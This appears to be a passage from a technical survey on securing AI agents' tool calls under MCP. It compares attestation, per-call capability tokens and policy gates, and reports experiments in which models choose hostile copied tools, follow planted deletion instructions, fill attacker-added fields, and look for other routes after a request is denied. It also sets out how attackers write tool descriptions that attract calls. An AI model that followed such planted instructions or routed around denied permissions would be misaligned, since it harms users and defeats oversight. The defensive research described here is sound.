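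Their remedy is to run each call in temporary copies of the tool that hold only the data their destination may see. They detected no leak in 153 attack runs. This limits what bad code can leak without anyone having to recognise it, but somebody must label the data first.

### Checking the program that runs

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACLE-MCP*, respond to changed code by checking the program on the provider's side at the time of each protected call. They use remote attestation, in which a machine produces signed evidence about the software it is running. A protected call goes through four steps:

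1. The host sets the limits of the call, such as the tool, the operation, the object and the permitted arguments.
2. A trusted verifier examines the evidence from the provider's machine and signs a result that is valid only briefly.
3. A separate service combines this result with the user's login authorisation and the limits from the host, and issues a short-lived permit called a lease.
4. A gate on the provider's side checks the lease, and that the expected program is still running, immediately before the tool's code starts.

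If ledger's operator replaced the program after the worker approved it, the definition would still match but the evidence would not, so the gate would refuse the call.

In one set of tests, the complete system blocked all 190 attack attempts and allowed all 30 legitimate calls. Without the check on the running program, the system blocked about 84% of the attacks and let replaced and compromised programs through. Checking the program only when the host first connected did not protect against later replacements.

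The extra work slowed calls. In a separate test with typical agent tasks, 95% of ordinary calls finished within 15.34 milliseconds, compared with 12.20 milliseconds for login authorisation alone. The difference is about 26%, but three milliseconds is very little beside the time a model takes to respond. The real delay could be longer, because Ding and colleagues simulated the attestation in these tests and ran everything locally. They checked signed evidence from a virtual security chip separately, but didn't measure how it would perform in production.

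Stricter timing also requires more requests to the verifier. Timing matters because an attacker can replace the program between the verifier's check and the call. When the gate accepted results up to 50 milliseconds old, it stopped every replacement of this kind in the tests. At 500 milliseconds it stopped 60%, and at five seconds it stopped none.

The system also needs the provider to install a gate that calls can't bypass and decide which programs it should accept. The worker's company could do this for ledger, which it runs itself, but an ordinary user can't make an outside provider do it.

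Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. The flawed version of git_add would have passed attestation because it was the expected software. In ACLE-MCP, only the lease's limits on arguments could have stopped a request for a file outside the project folder.

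## The case for authorising each action

In the git_add case, the right tool received a harmful request. Supporters of per-call authorisation conclude from such cases that neither a tool's name nor its verified identity should give it standing permission. They would check each call against what the user authorised for that task.

Under binding, permissions depend on the server's identity *i*, the tool's name *n* and the definition's digest *h*, none of which reflects what the agent is about to do. A per-call decision has two more inputs:

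allow(*i*, *n*, *h*, *a*, *q*)

*a* is the call's arguments and *q* is what the user has authorised. A worker who asks about invoice 1182 has authorised looking up only that invoice, but the "Always Allow" setting covers every invoice in the company's accounts.

### What a gate on tools leaves out

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes two controls that developers often treat as one. Capability gating limits which tools an agent can call, while per-call authorisation checks whether a specific call, with specific argument values, may run in the current session. Validating a call against a schema can catch a malformed account number, but it can't show whether a well-formed one belongs to the company or to an attacker.

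The audit covered three sets of public source code:

- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach a callback, but its return value doesn't block the call. They can also add human approval, which is off by default.
- LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments.
- The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, restricts actions through a fixed list and the scope of an access key. Within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and other payment details that the model supplies.

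All three had a gate on tools, but none had a default check that examined the argument values and refused the call if they failed. Developers can change these defaults, and Mellafe Zuvic does not claim that they are vulnerabilities. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have checks of its own.

The gap matters because models attempt calls that nobody authorised. In a companion test of 27 models, hostile text presented a dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%.

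Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It refuses any call that uses a tool the operator's policy doesn't list, gives a restricted argument a value outside its permitted set, or makes a payment above a ceiling. Some calls also need a key that prevents accidental repeats. If the check itself produces an error, ScopeGate refuses the call.

In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, a fixed model output contained a call to change a payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's normal code made the change, but ScopeGate refused the same call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. The prepared attacks had exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which accepted the special value "not a number" as a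 payment amount because a simple comparison with the ceiling didn't catch it.

### Who decides what the task allows

ScopeGate's rules must come from the operator, not from a model. If a model wrote its own limits after reading a hostile email, the email could corrupt both the call and the rule that should block it.

The operator of ledger can't know in advance that a worker will ask about invoice 1182. Permitting every invoice number would be standing permission again. Asking the worker to approve each lookup would supply the missing information, but it would also bring back the tedium that made the worker choose "Always Allow".

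A third option is to take the limits from the user's own request. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) does this for sensitive arguments. Its system records which values appeared in trusted places, such as the user's instruction, and which appeared only in untrusted text. If the worker types "pay Acme" and an email supplies a different recipient, the system blocks payment to that recipient.

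Authorising each action works best when the request is specific. If a worker asks the agent to pay everything due this week, the recipients have to come from tool results, and someone must already have decided which results to trust.

### Capability tokens

AGENTCAP turns each decision into a capability token, following the remedy Hardy proposed after the accident at Tymshare. In Hardy's design, the compiler would have held one token for its statistics file, and the customer would have supplied another for the debugging output. The compiler would not have needed file names, and a customer with no right to the billing file could not have supplied a token for it.

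An AGENTCAP token is a signed record. Its main fields are:

- the agent and the session it belongs to;
- an action and a resource, such as writing to a bank account's transfers;
- the declared purpose, such as paying a bill;
- an expiry time and a maximum number of calls;
- other permissions that the agent must already hold, or must not hold at the same time.

In the published banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must first have permission to read the balance.

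A policy engine outside the model issues the tokens. It checks that the agent is not restricted, that the tool is in its catalogue, and that sensitive arguments come from an acceptable source. It then checks the declared purpose, the agent's trust score, the prerequisites and any forbidden combinations. Because the model declares the purpose, the declaration is not evidence of good intent, but the policy limits which purposes the model can declare.

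When the agent makes a call, a separate gateway verifies the token's signature, expiry and remaining number of calls, confirms that the token hasn't been revoked, and checks that the agent, action and resource match. It forwards the call only if every check passes. In tests, issuing a token and checking it each took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks that hide hostile instructions in the material an agent reads:

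| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP | User tasks completed under attack, without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

Some of the remaining attacks were only meant to produce a misleading written answer, which a check on tool calls can't stop. The others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from fields that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

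The reduction in attacks is large, but the tests favoured the defence. The researchers wrote the policies by hand from the tool schemas and the descriptions of the users' tasks, then froze them before the tests. A company doesn't know in advance what its workers will request. The researchers also ran each condition only once, and no attacker adapted to the defence. When there was no attack, AGENTCAP lowered the share of completed tasks by between 2 and 7 percentage points.

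Each refusal also cuts the agent's trust score by 30%, from a starting value of 0.8 in the default settings. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so one refused call would block payments. The score recovers by 1% of its distance from 1 after each normal outcome, so the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could send money again. An attacker might therefore be able to stop the company from paying its bills, even without being able to steal money.

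### Microsoft's check before the call

A host can also check each call without issuing tokens. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project in public preview, places a policy check between the MCP client and the servers. Microsoft (2026) lists adapters for LangGraph and LlamaIndex, so developers can add the check to two of the frameworks that lacked one.

Microsoft supports the design with an internal test in which agents restrained only by written safety instructions violated policy at a rate of about 27%. This is a reason not to rely on instructions, but it doesn't measure how well the toolkit works.

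Under Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, the check receives the agent's identity, the tool's name and the arguments. It then takes five steps:

1. It refuses the call if the tool's name is on the deny list.
2. If there is an allow list, it refuses any name that isn't on it.
3. It requests approval if the name is on a list of sensitive tools.
4. It refuses the call if the agent has used up its allowance of calls.
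5. It allows whatever remains.

The policy check doesn't take the server as an input, so an administrator who puts read_invoice on the allow list allows it from both ledger and quickcharts. Default-deny doesn't help either, because the sample policy in Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in dotnet with the Agent Governance Toolkit* refuses only tools whose names aren't listed, and quickcharts' copy has a listed name.

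A separate scanner in the toolkit does record each tool's server, along with the tool's name and hashes of its description and schema. It also looks for similar names on other servers. In the Rust version, Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.3.0*, the scanner warns about exact duplicates and names that differ by at most two single-character edits. It would warn about read-invoice, which is one edit away from read_invoice. But it would miss Read-Invoice, which is three edits away because two letters change case and the underscore becomes a hyphen. A host that normalises case and punctuation would still give Read-Invoice and read_invoice the same key.

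If a rule names a tool but not its server, an administrator can still tie the rule to one server by placing the check in front of that server. Microsoft's *MCP Governance Policies* describes a proxy that runs in front of a single server and has its own rules. The company could put one in front of quickcharts and allow only the tool that draws charts. If the host then sent a read_invoice call to quickcharts by mistake, the proxy would refuse it before the invoice number left the machine.

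The proxy's rules can also restrict arguments, for example by limiting file reads to one folder, but they apply to only one call at a time. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, an agent allowed to read a database and post messages could publish the customer list, because each step is allowed. Microsoft also warns that the policy engine allows every action if a developer forgets to load any policies.

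### Ledger, quickcharts and one invoice

Suppose the host issues a token for each lookup, and the worker asks about invoice 1182. The token permits one call to read_invoice with that number and expires after 30 seconds. The table compares this token with the binding described earlier, under which the worker has given ledger's tool a standing approval. "Stopped" means that the host refuses the call or asks the worker first.

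| Call | Binding with standing approval | Token with a bare tool name | Token with the full binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger's tool, invoice 1182 | runs | runs | runs |
| Ledger's tool, invoice 1183 | runs | stopped | stopped |
| Quickcharts' copy, invoice 1182 | stopped | runs | stopped |
| Quickcharts' copy, invoice 1183 | stopped | stopped | stopped |

The second row shows a legitimate tool being misused. An email could lead the model to look up another supplier's invoice, and the call would pass even a perfect check of ledger's identity. In the third row, the call goes to the wrong company, and a perfect check that the call fits the task would not stop it.

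Even if the token contains only a bare tool name, the host still limits the damage. Quickcharts receives one invoice number, and only when the worker has asked about that invoice. If the token also restricts which arguments the call may contain, quickcharts can't obtain bank details by adding a field for them, but it can still return a forged invoice.

A later check on the payment might catch the forged account number, since AGENTCAP can refuse a recipient that appears only in untrusted text. But the policy would probably label ledger's invoices as trusted so that the agent could pay them. If the policy identified ledger's tool only by name, the forged invoice would also be labelled as trusted, and the payment would pass the check.

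Published token formats don't require a token to identify the server. AGENTCAP has fields for the action and the resource but not for the server, though a company could put the ledger server's address in the resource field. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that the attacker controls text and messages, and they leave delegation across independently run servers to future work, so their tests provide little evidence about a hostile provider with a copied tool. ScopeGate also doesn't distinguish between servers, because it looks up its rules by tool name alone.

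The token in Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, comes closer on paper:

*c* = (*t*, *params*, *scope*, *ttl*, *σ*)

Here *t* is the tool, *params* the permitted arguments, *scope* the type of operation (read, write or execute), *ttl* the token's lifetime, and *σ* the issuer's signature. Acharya and Gupta define a tool as something a particular server hosts. In their formal model, ledger's read_invoice and quickcharts' copy are therefore different tools, and a token for one is not valid for the other.

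Software has to represent *t* somehow, and the framework doesn't specify how. If a developer uses the string "read_invoice", both tools have the same *t*, so it no longer distinguishes them. A separate layer of the design checks each definition against the server's public key, which could restore the distinction if both layers identified tools in the same way. Acharya and Gupta have not implemented the framework, so there is no working code to show how *t* would be represented.

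A host could avoid the ambiguity by including the whole binding in the token:

```json
{
  "server": "https://ledger.example",
  "tool": "read_invoice",
  "definition_digest": "sha256:D1",
  "arguments": { "invoice_number": "1182" },
  "max_calls": 1,
  "expires_in_seconds": 30
}
```

This is close to Hardy's idea, because the token determines both which tool receives the call and whether the call may run. As with binding, the host must still send the call over the connection it has checked.

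It also matters who checks the token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) has the service that receives a token validate it. That protects ledger from an agent without permission, but it doesn't protect the worker from quickcharts, which would skip the check. Quickcharts could also keep a token sent to it by mistake and try to use it at ledger. The proposal guards against this by tying each token to one agent, which can be asked to prove its identity.

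*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts the authorisation check in a broker that every tool call must pass through. In the study's tests, the broker blocked all four kinds of attack, including a confused deputy and a stolen token. Because the broker checks each call before it reaches a tool, it doesn't depend on an untrusted server to enforce anything.

### Signed records with hostile instructions

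Even a token with the full binding doesn't show whether the user wanted the call. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested this with agents that could delete files. A gate outside the model checked the cryptographic tag on each record before the agent could read it, and rejected every forged, altered or unsigned record. In some trials, however, a legitimate source had tagged a record containing an attacker's instruction to delete files. The tag was valid, so the agent received the instruction.

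The software running the agent held a token that permitted deletions in one folder. When the hostile record named files outside that folder, the agents often tried to delete them, and the gate refused every attempt. When it named files inside the folder, the agents deleted something in about three-quarters of the trials. The gate correctly allowed those deletions because the token covered them.

Some of the refused attempts used a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location. The link was inside the permitted folder but pointed outside it. A check on the text of the path would have allowed all of these attempts, but the gate stopped them because it followed the link before deciding. Here too, a permitted name referred to something the permission was not meant to cover.

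Leong describes the experiment as a test of whether the gate's fixed rules work, not of how well they would resist a determined attacker. The deletions inside the folder are still good evidence of the limit, because they required no attack on the gate. A token covering only the files the user asked to delete would have reduced the loss, because the hostile record could not have added others.

### The three views and the four harms

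An approach can prevent one of the four harms in the quickcharts attack but do little to prevent another. The table assumes developers implement each approach correctly and use it alone.

| Harm | Unique names | Binding to server and definition | Authorising each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call goes to the wrong server | Prevented while each nickname leads to the right operator | Prevented, even if a nickname changes hands | Prevented only if the permission identifies the server |
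| The wrong tool gets a permission | Prevented on the same condition | Prevented, and a changed definition loses its permission | Limited to what the task allows |
| Arguments reach the wrong party | Prevented only if a mix-up between tools is the cause | Automatic calls to unapproved tools prevented; misuse by an approved provider not prevented | Limited to the values that the task allows |
| The user believes a false result | Prevented only if a mix-up between tools is the cause | Not prevented if an approved provider lies | Not prevented, though a check may stop a later payment |

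## Do models choose the right server? The 2026 misbinding experiments

When Anbiaee and colleagues tested five models in 2026, three selected the hostile tool every time it closely copied a trusted one. The Cursor tests were more encouraging, because the model chose correctly and the host ran the wrong tool. The model's choice matters because unique names, bindings and call permissions all govern what the host does after the model has selected a tool. If models reliably selected the right provider's tool, the attack on ledger would rarely get that far.

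### One trusted server and one hostile server

The researchers connected a client to two servers. The trusted server offered a single tool, data_fetch_and_store, which takes a dataset's identifier and a destination, fetches the dataset and stores it there. The hostile server also offered one tool, and the researchers varied three things about it:

- The name was either identical to the trusted tool's or unrelated to the task.
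- The description was unrelated, copied word for word, or "authority-enhanced", meaning that it described the same task but added claims such as official verification.
- The input schema was either compatible, so that the tool accepted the arguments for this task, or incompatible, with arguments for something else.

The researchers combined two names, three descriptions and two schemas to make 12 versions of the hostile tool. They wrote ten requests for the same job, five in ordinary wording and five that stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. They gave each model every request five times with each version, for 50 runs per version per model and 3,000 runs in all.

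A run could end in four ways. The client selected the hostile tool (*A*), selected the trusted tool (*L*), asked the user or declined to choose (*C*), or ran nothing (*F*). The main measure is the violation rate, the share of runs in which the client selected the hostile tool:

VR = *A* / (*A* + *L* + *C* + *F*)

The clarification rate is the same fraction with *C* on top. No run ended in *F*.

### What the five models chose

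The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model selected the hostile tool. A number in brackets is the percentage in which the model asked the user.

| Name | Description | Schema | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated | copied | compatible | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| unrelated | authoritative | compatible | 4 | 20 | 50 | 42 (56) | 0 (22) |
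| copied | unrelated | incompatible | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (20) | 0 (2) |
| copied | unrelated | compatible | 12 | 40 | 28 | 60 (22) | 0 (22) |
| copied | copied | incompatible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (46) | 0 (22) |
| copied | copied | compatible | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 (16) | 6 (94) |
| copied | authoritative | incompatible | 4 | 18 | 56 | 2 (52) | 0 (24) |
| copied | authoritative | compatible | 96 | 100 | 100 | 70 (30) | 26 (74) |

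The other four versions all had unrelated names, and each also had either an unrelated description or a schema that didn't fit. Every model selected the trusted tool in all of those runs.

When the untrusted tool was a full copy, with the same name and description and a compatible schema, no model selected the trusted tool in 250 runs. Half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or provider, but this wording gave no protection.

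The effect of copying a tool's name, description or schema depended on whether the other two were copied as well. GPT-5.4 selected the full copy in 100% of runs. This fell to 0% when only the name was changed or only the schema was made incompatible, and to 12% when only the description was changed. When only the name was copied, with an unrelated description and an incompatible schema, the hostile tool was selected in one run out of 250.

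Schema compatibility made the most consistent difference. With the name and description both copied, a compatible schema raised the average violation rate across the five models from 0% to 78%. This makes sense, because a schema that requires the wrong arguments shows that the tool can't do the job. But models sometimes selected a tool with an incompatible schema when its description was authoritative. DeepSeek V3 did so in 56% of runs and Qwen3.7 Max in 18%. The arguments of such a call may be of little use to an attacker, but the hostile server can still return a false result.

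An attacker doesn't need the trusted tool's name either. When the hostile tool had an unrelated name, an authoritative description and a compatible schema, DeepSeek V3 chose it in half of its runs. When the researchers repeated this test with five different unrelated names, DeepSeek V3's average rose to 70%. GPT-5.4's rose from 4% to 25%, so the main experiment had happened to use a name that made GPT-5.4 look safer than it was. GPT-5.4's results varied widely by name, with no violations for one and many for another.

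The exact wording of the authoritative description mattered less. The researchers tried five versions alongside a copied name and a compatible schema, and the averages stayed within two percentage points of those in the table.

### Why the full copy won every time

A model has no good reason to prefer a full copy of a trusted tool to the original. If the models had been guessing, they would have picked the trusted tool about half the time. Something else must have influenced their choice, and the obvious candidate is the order in which the client listed the two tools. Anbiaee and colleagues don't report that order, or how the client routed a call when both tools had the same name.

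Earlier experiments found that the order of the tools matters a lot. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave GPT-4.1 two tools with the same function, description and arguments. The model used the first one correctly in 80% of test cases and the second in 14%. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, never used the second.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable tools, all from ordinary providers with nothing to hide. They gave each tool a turn at the top of the list and measured how far the models' choices were from an even split:

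*δ* = ½ Σ |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|

Here *K* is the number of tools and *P*ᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool *i*, or to position *i* in the list. A model that always picked the same one of five tools would score 0.8, and a model with no preference would score 0. The seven models' average scores for list position ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. A model usually either had a clear favourite tool or, when no tool stood out, favoured certain list positions.

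When the hostile tool is a full copy of the trusted one, neither stands out at all. If the hostile tool was always in the position the models prefer, its position could explain much of the 100%, and reversing the list might have produced nearly 100% for the trusted tool. The figure is therefore better read as evidence that these models can't tell a copy from the original than as the rate an attacker should expect.

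Routing is a less likely explanation. Two versions of the hostile tool had a copied name and a compatible schema and differed only in their descriptions. A client that routed calls by the bare name would have treated them alike, but GPT-5.4's violation rate was 12% with the unrelated description and 100% with the copied one. The model could probably specify which tool to call.

Tool order can't easily explain the rest of the table. The models almost never chose the hostile tool when its name and description were unrelated to the task, regardless of its position in the list.

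### Consistent choices and clarifying questions

Anbiaee and colleagues also measured whether a model made the same choice each time it received the same request. They compared each run with the next, which gives four comparisons for five runs. A comparison scores 1 if the client selected the same tool from the same provider both times, and 0 otherwise. The average over all comparisons and requests is the resolved binding stability.

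GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 for stability against the full copy because it called the attacker's tool every time. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.00 because it nearly always asked the user, and a question doesn't count as a selection. A high stability score therefore doesn't show that a model chooses the right server.

Qwen3.7 Max had a violation rate of 20% and a stability of 1.00 when the hostile tool had an unrelated name, an authoritative description and a compatible schema. It must therefore have selected that tool every time for two of the ten requests and never for the other eight. A tester who tried only one of those eight requests, even a thousand times, might have concluded that the client was safe.

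Claude Sonnet 5 did best at avoiding the attacker, but it did so by asking the user to choose. A user who sees two tools with the same name and description knows no more than the model did, unless the host also shows which server each tool comes from. When the hostile description was authoritative instead of copied, Claude Sonnet 5's clarification rate fell from 94% to 74%, and its violation rate rose from 6% to 26%.

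Some of the questions were unnecessary. When one tool copied the other's name and description but had an incompatible schema, only one of them could do the job. Claude Sonnet 5 still asked in 22% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 46%.

### Several hostile tools at once

An attacker who runs a server can add more tools to it at little cost. The researchers therefore repeated the six versions with copied names using three, five and ten hostile tools, and gave the extra ones slightly different names where the client didn't allow duplicates. Selecting any of them counted as a violation. The table shows violation rates for four combinations:

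| Model | Hostile tools' metadata | 1 tool | 3 tools | 5 tools | 10 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | copied description, incompatible schema | 0% | 12% | 26% | 34% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | unrelated description, compatible schema | 40% | 86% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | authoritative description, compatible schema | 26% | 34% | 36% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3 | authoritative description, incompatible schema | 56% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

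GPT-5.4 never selected a copied tool with an incompatible schema when there was only one, but with ten it did so in a third of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 still never selected one when there were ten, but its clarification rate rose from 22% to 100%, so an attacker could make it ask a question every time before doing the job.

DeepSeek V3 became safer as the number of hostile tools grew. Anbiaee and colleagues describe this as a redistribution of its choices but don't explain it. Perhaps the trusted tool stood out once it was the only one of eleven whose schema fit.

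### How precise the rates are

Fifty runs leave some uncertainty even when all of them agree. For 50 successes out of 50, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range for a proportion, is

50 / (50 + 1.96²) ≈ 0.93.

By the same method, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

The calculation treats the runs as 50 independent trials, but they were ten requests, each repeated five times. Qwen3.7 Max's behaviour shows that repeating a request can add no new information. If each request counts only once, ten out of ten gives a lower end of about 72%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 88% in a second set of 50 runs with the full copy, close to the original 84%, so the results seem repeatable for these requests.

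The bigger limitation is that the experiments used only one task and one trusted tool. A model might be more careful with a payment than with a dataset, and a real host may list dozens of tools. Models released since then may ask more questions or notice smaller clues, but no model can find a difference between two identical definitions, so the host has to supply one.

### Descriptions written to attract calls

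Anbiaee and colleagues kept their hostile descriptions simple so that they could compare them. Other researchers have tried to find out how strongly a description can attract calls when it is designed to.

Small edits to a tool's description can strongly affect whether a model chooses it. Faghih and colleagues took test cases with one suitable tool and added a second with the same interface, numbering the two names 1 and 2. They edited one description and ran every case in both orders to cancel out the effect of position. When an added sentence called the tool the most effective for its purpose and told the model to use it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78% of cases and the original in 11%. With a note that the tool was "actively maintained", the figures were 80% and 19%. When several edits were combined, the ratio of edited to original tool use reached 12 to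 1.

The reasoning model o4-mini was the most easily swayed of the ten models in a wider comparison. It used tools with the assertive sentence about 17 times as often as competing tools. Reasoning before acting therefore does not necessarily make a model harder to influence.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, automated the writing. Their attack, ToolHijacker, is aimed at agents with so many tools that the software first retrieves a shortlist, often of five, and shows only those to the model. The attacker can't see the agent, its tools or its users' requests, and so builds a private imitation with a different model and five sample requests. The hostile description has two parts:

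1. The first part describes what the tool does in words close to the sample requests, so that the tool reaches the shortlist.
2. The second part persuades the model to choose it. An attacking model writes variants, tries them on the imitation agent, keeps the best and writes new variants of those.

In one test with GPT-4o, the first part alone always got the tool onto the shortlist, but the model chose it only 5% of the time. With the second part alone, the model chose it 63% of the time, and with both parts, 99%. Across seven tasks in each of two tool collections, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool in 96% of cases with the first collection and 85% with the second. The second collection contained 9,650 legitimate tools, plus one the attacker had added.

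None of the five defences Shi and colleagues tried was good enough. Two train a model to ignore instructions hidden in data, but the attack still succeeded against them in at least 87% of cases. The hostile tool descriptions contained few obvious commands for the model to ignore, since most of their text was about the task. The other three defences look for suspicious text, and they missed most or all of the hostile descriptions. Each was tested on only seven hostile descriptions per collection and method, so the exact detection rates mean little.

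*ToolTweak* (2025) describes a similar attack that rewrites names as well as descriptions, and raises a tool's share of calls from about 20% to as much as 81%. Two defences reduced the effect: paraphrasing every description before the model reads it, and filtering out text with high perplexity, which is text to which a language model assigns low probability. Paraphrasing should weaken a carefully tuned sentence, but two identical descriptions would still have the same meaning afterwards.

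*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) describes a newer attack designed to pass perplexity filters. It starts with variants of an honest tool's description and has a model rewrite them. After each round, the model is given the versions that won, the versions that lost and a measure of how natural each one reads. Producing a description takes about four and a half minutes per task. On two sets of tasks, GPT-5 chose the resulting tools in 92% and 90% of cases, although the researchers had tuned them on a different model. They also tried ToolHijacker, the 2025 attack, on GPT-5, which is considerably stronger than the models that attack was first tested on. It still succeeded in 81% and 89% of cases.

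Giving the agent more legitimate tools to choose from helped only a little. With the model used for tuning, the new attack's success rate fell from 89% to 80% when the agent had 20 tools instead of 10. In a separate test, three legitimate tools could each do the job, but the agent still chose the hostile one 76% of the time.

Low attack success rates in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) seem to conflict with the other findings, but they don't measure tool selection alone. The benchmark gave hostile tools the trusted tool's name with a suffix such as _v1. Attacks using these names succeeded in only 15% of cases on average over ten models, and never on GPT-5. An attack counted as successful only if the model selected the hostile tool and then obeyed a harmful instruction in a fake error message. GPT-5 obeyed such messages in about 1% of cases even when the hostile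 tool had no competitor, so its zero success rate is almost no evidence of which tool it selected.

Two more results from the same benchmark confirm this. Zhang and colleagues also tested tools described as the best in the world. On GPT-5, these attacks succeeded in 1% of cases when they relied on the fake error. They succeeded in 86% when the tool only had to receive an unnecessary argument, so GPT-5 must have selected the tool in at least 86% of those cases.

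### Consequences for names, bindings and permissions

The main experiment gives some support to unique names. When the hostile tool had a copied description and a compatible schema, replacing its copied name with an unrelated one reduced the violation rate to zero for every model except DeepSeek V3. However, adding prefixes doesn't make names unrelated. The names mcp_ledger_read_invoice and mcp_quickcharts_read_invoice both end in read_invoice, and none of the 12 versions resembled this. The numbered pairs that Faghih and colleagues used are closer, and in their tests a single sentence in the description affected the model's choice more than anything else.

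A prefix can distinguish the two tools, but it can't ensure that the model chooses the one from ledger. If the quickcharts tool has the more attractive description, the worker may see a request to approve it each time they ask about an invoice.

Binding has the same gap. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend such protection, including signed definitions and stable identifiers tied to the provider, but they didn't test it. If models chose the copy as often as they did in the experiment, a host with perfect bindings would keep data from the attacker by refusing the copy each time, but it might also block nearly every invoice lookup. Showing the model each tool's verified provider might help it choose correctly, but none of these experiments tested that.

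Asking the worker helps only if the worker can recognise the right tool. Dai and colleagues had people rank six descriptions of a tool from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The honest description averaged 4.03, and the one their attack generated averaged 4.00. ToolHijacker's descriptions, which often contain phrases such as "always select this tool", averaged 2.68. People noticed the crude descriptions but couldn't tell a well-written malicious one from the honest one by the description alone.

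Two proposals for making tool selection fairer also don't establish who provides each tool. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest filtering for suitable tools and then picking one at random. That removes the effect of order and wording among honest providers, but it would give an exact copy half of ledger's calls. Faghih and colleagues suggest giving models a record of each tool's past behavior. The host would have to attach that record to a verified provider, or the copy would inherit ledger's good reputation.

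Limits on each call matter most for restricting what the model sends after it chooses the wrong tool. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, hostile tools included a parameter unrelated to their purpose, such as the name of the model running the agent. When no competing tool was available, the models filled it in 77% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 99% of the time. A model would therefore quite likely fill in an extra field for the supplier's bank details, unless the permission limited the call's arguments.

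## What to do with ambiguous matches, and how to test for them

Even a careful host will encounter tools that it can't match to anything the user has approved. Ledger's developers may have changed a definition, or two servers may offer tools with the same key. The host can then choose a tool silently, ask the user, leave the tool out of the list that the model receives, or refuse the call and return an error.

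### Five ambiguous cases

| Case | Silent choice | Asking the user | Hiding the tool | Refusing the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tools have the same key | Load order may decide who gets the data | Works if the prompt identifies both servers | Safe if the host hides the unapproved tool | Safe, but a hostile server can block a trusted tool |
| The host has no record of the server | An attacker's tool may run | Reasonable once, when the user connects the server | The server is useless until the user approves it | The same, but the model wastes a call |
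| The definition's digest has changed | The host accepts hostile edits | Frequent prompts after routine updates | The model may turn to a rival tool | The task stops until the user approves the change |
| Two capability labels fit | The tool may get the wider permission | The user may not understand the labels | The user loses a useful tool | An administrator has to correct the rule |
| The name contains look-alike characters | The result depends on how the host converts them | The user can't see the difference | Few honest tools disappear | Few honest tools stop working |

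Silently choosing one match is the most dangerous response, because an attacker can receive data without anyone noticing. Kumar (2026), in *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested seven open-source products whose AI agents send each other tasks by name. When a hostile agent took a trusted agent's name, six of the products sent it the request meant for the trusted agent. Three used the first agent with that name and three used the last, so the attacker only had to be first or last in the order, depending on the product. The seventh put both agents on the same route. Google's Python framework logged a warning about the duplicate but sent the request anyway.

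Refusing duplicates stops this kind of attack. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 12 agent frameworks against 45 attack scenarios. In 14 scenarios, the hostile server reused a trusted tool's name, and Pydantic AI rejected the duplicate before the model ran. Attacks succeeded in 16.6% of Pydantic AI's runs, compared with 23% to 26% for nine of the other frameworks. But the error also stopped the agent from doing the user's task, a drawback shared with the OpenAI Agents SDK.

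Hiding a single tool does less damage, but it can steer the model towards the attacker's tool. If the host hides ledger's read_invoice because its digest has changed, the copy from quickcharts may be the only invoice tool left. Refusing a request can have the same effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that agents look for another route when someone denies a request. The host therefore has to apply the same rule to every tool, including any the model tries next.

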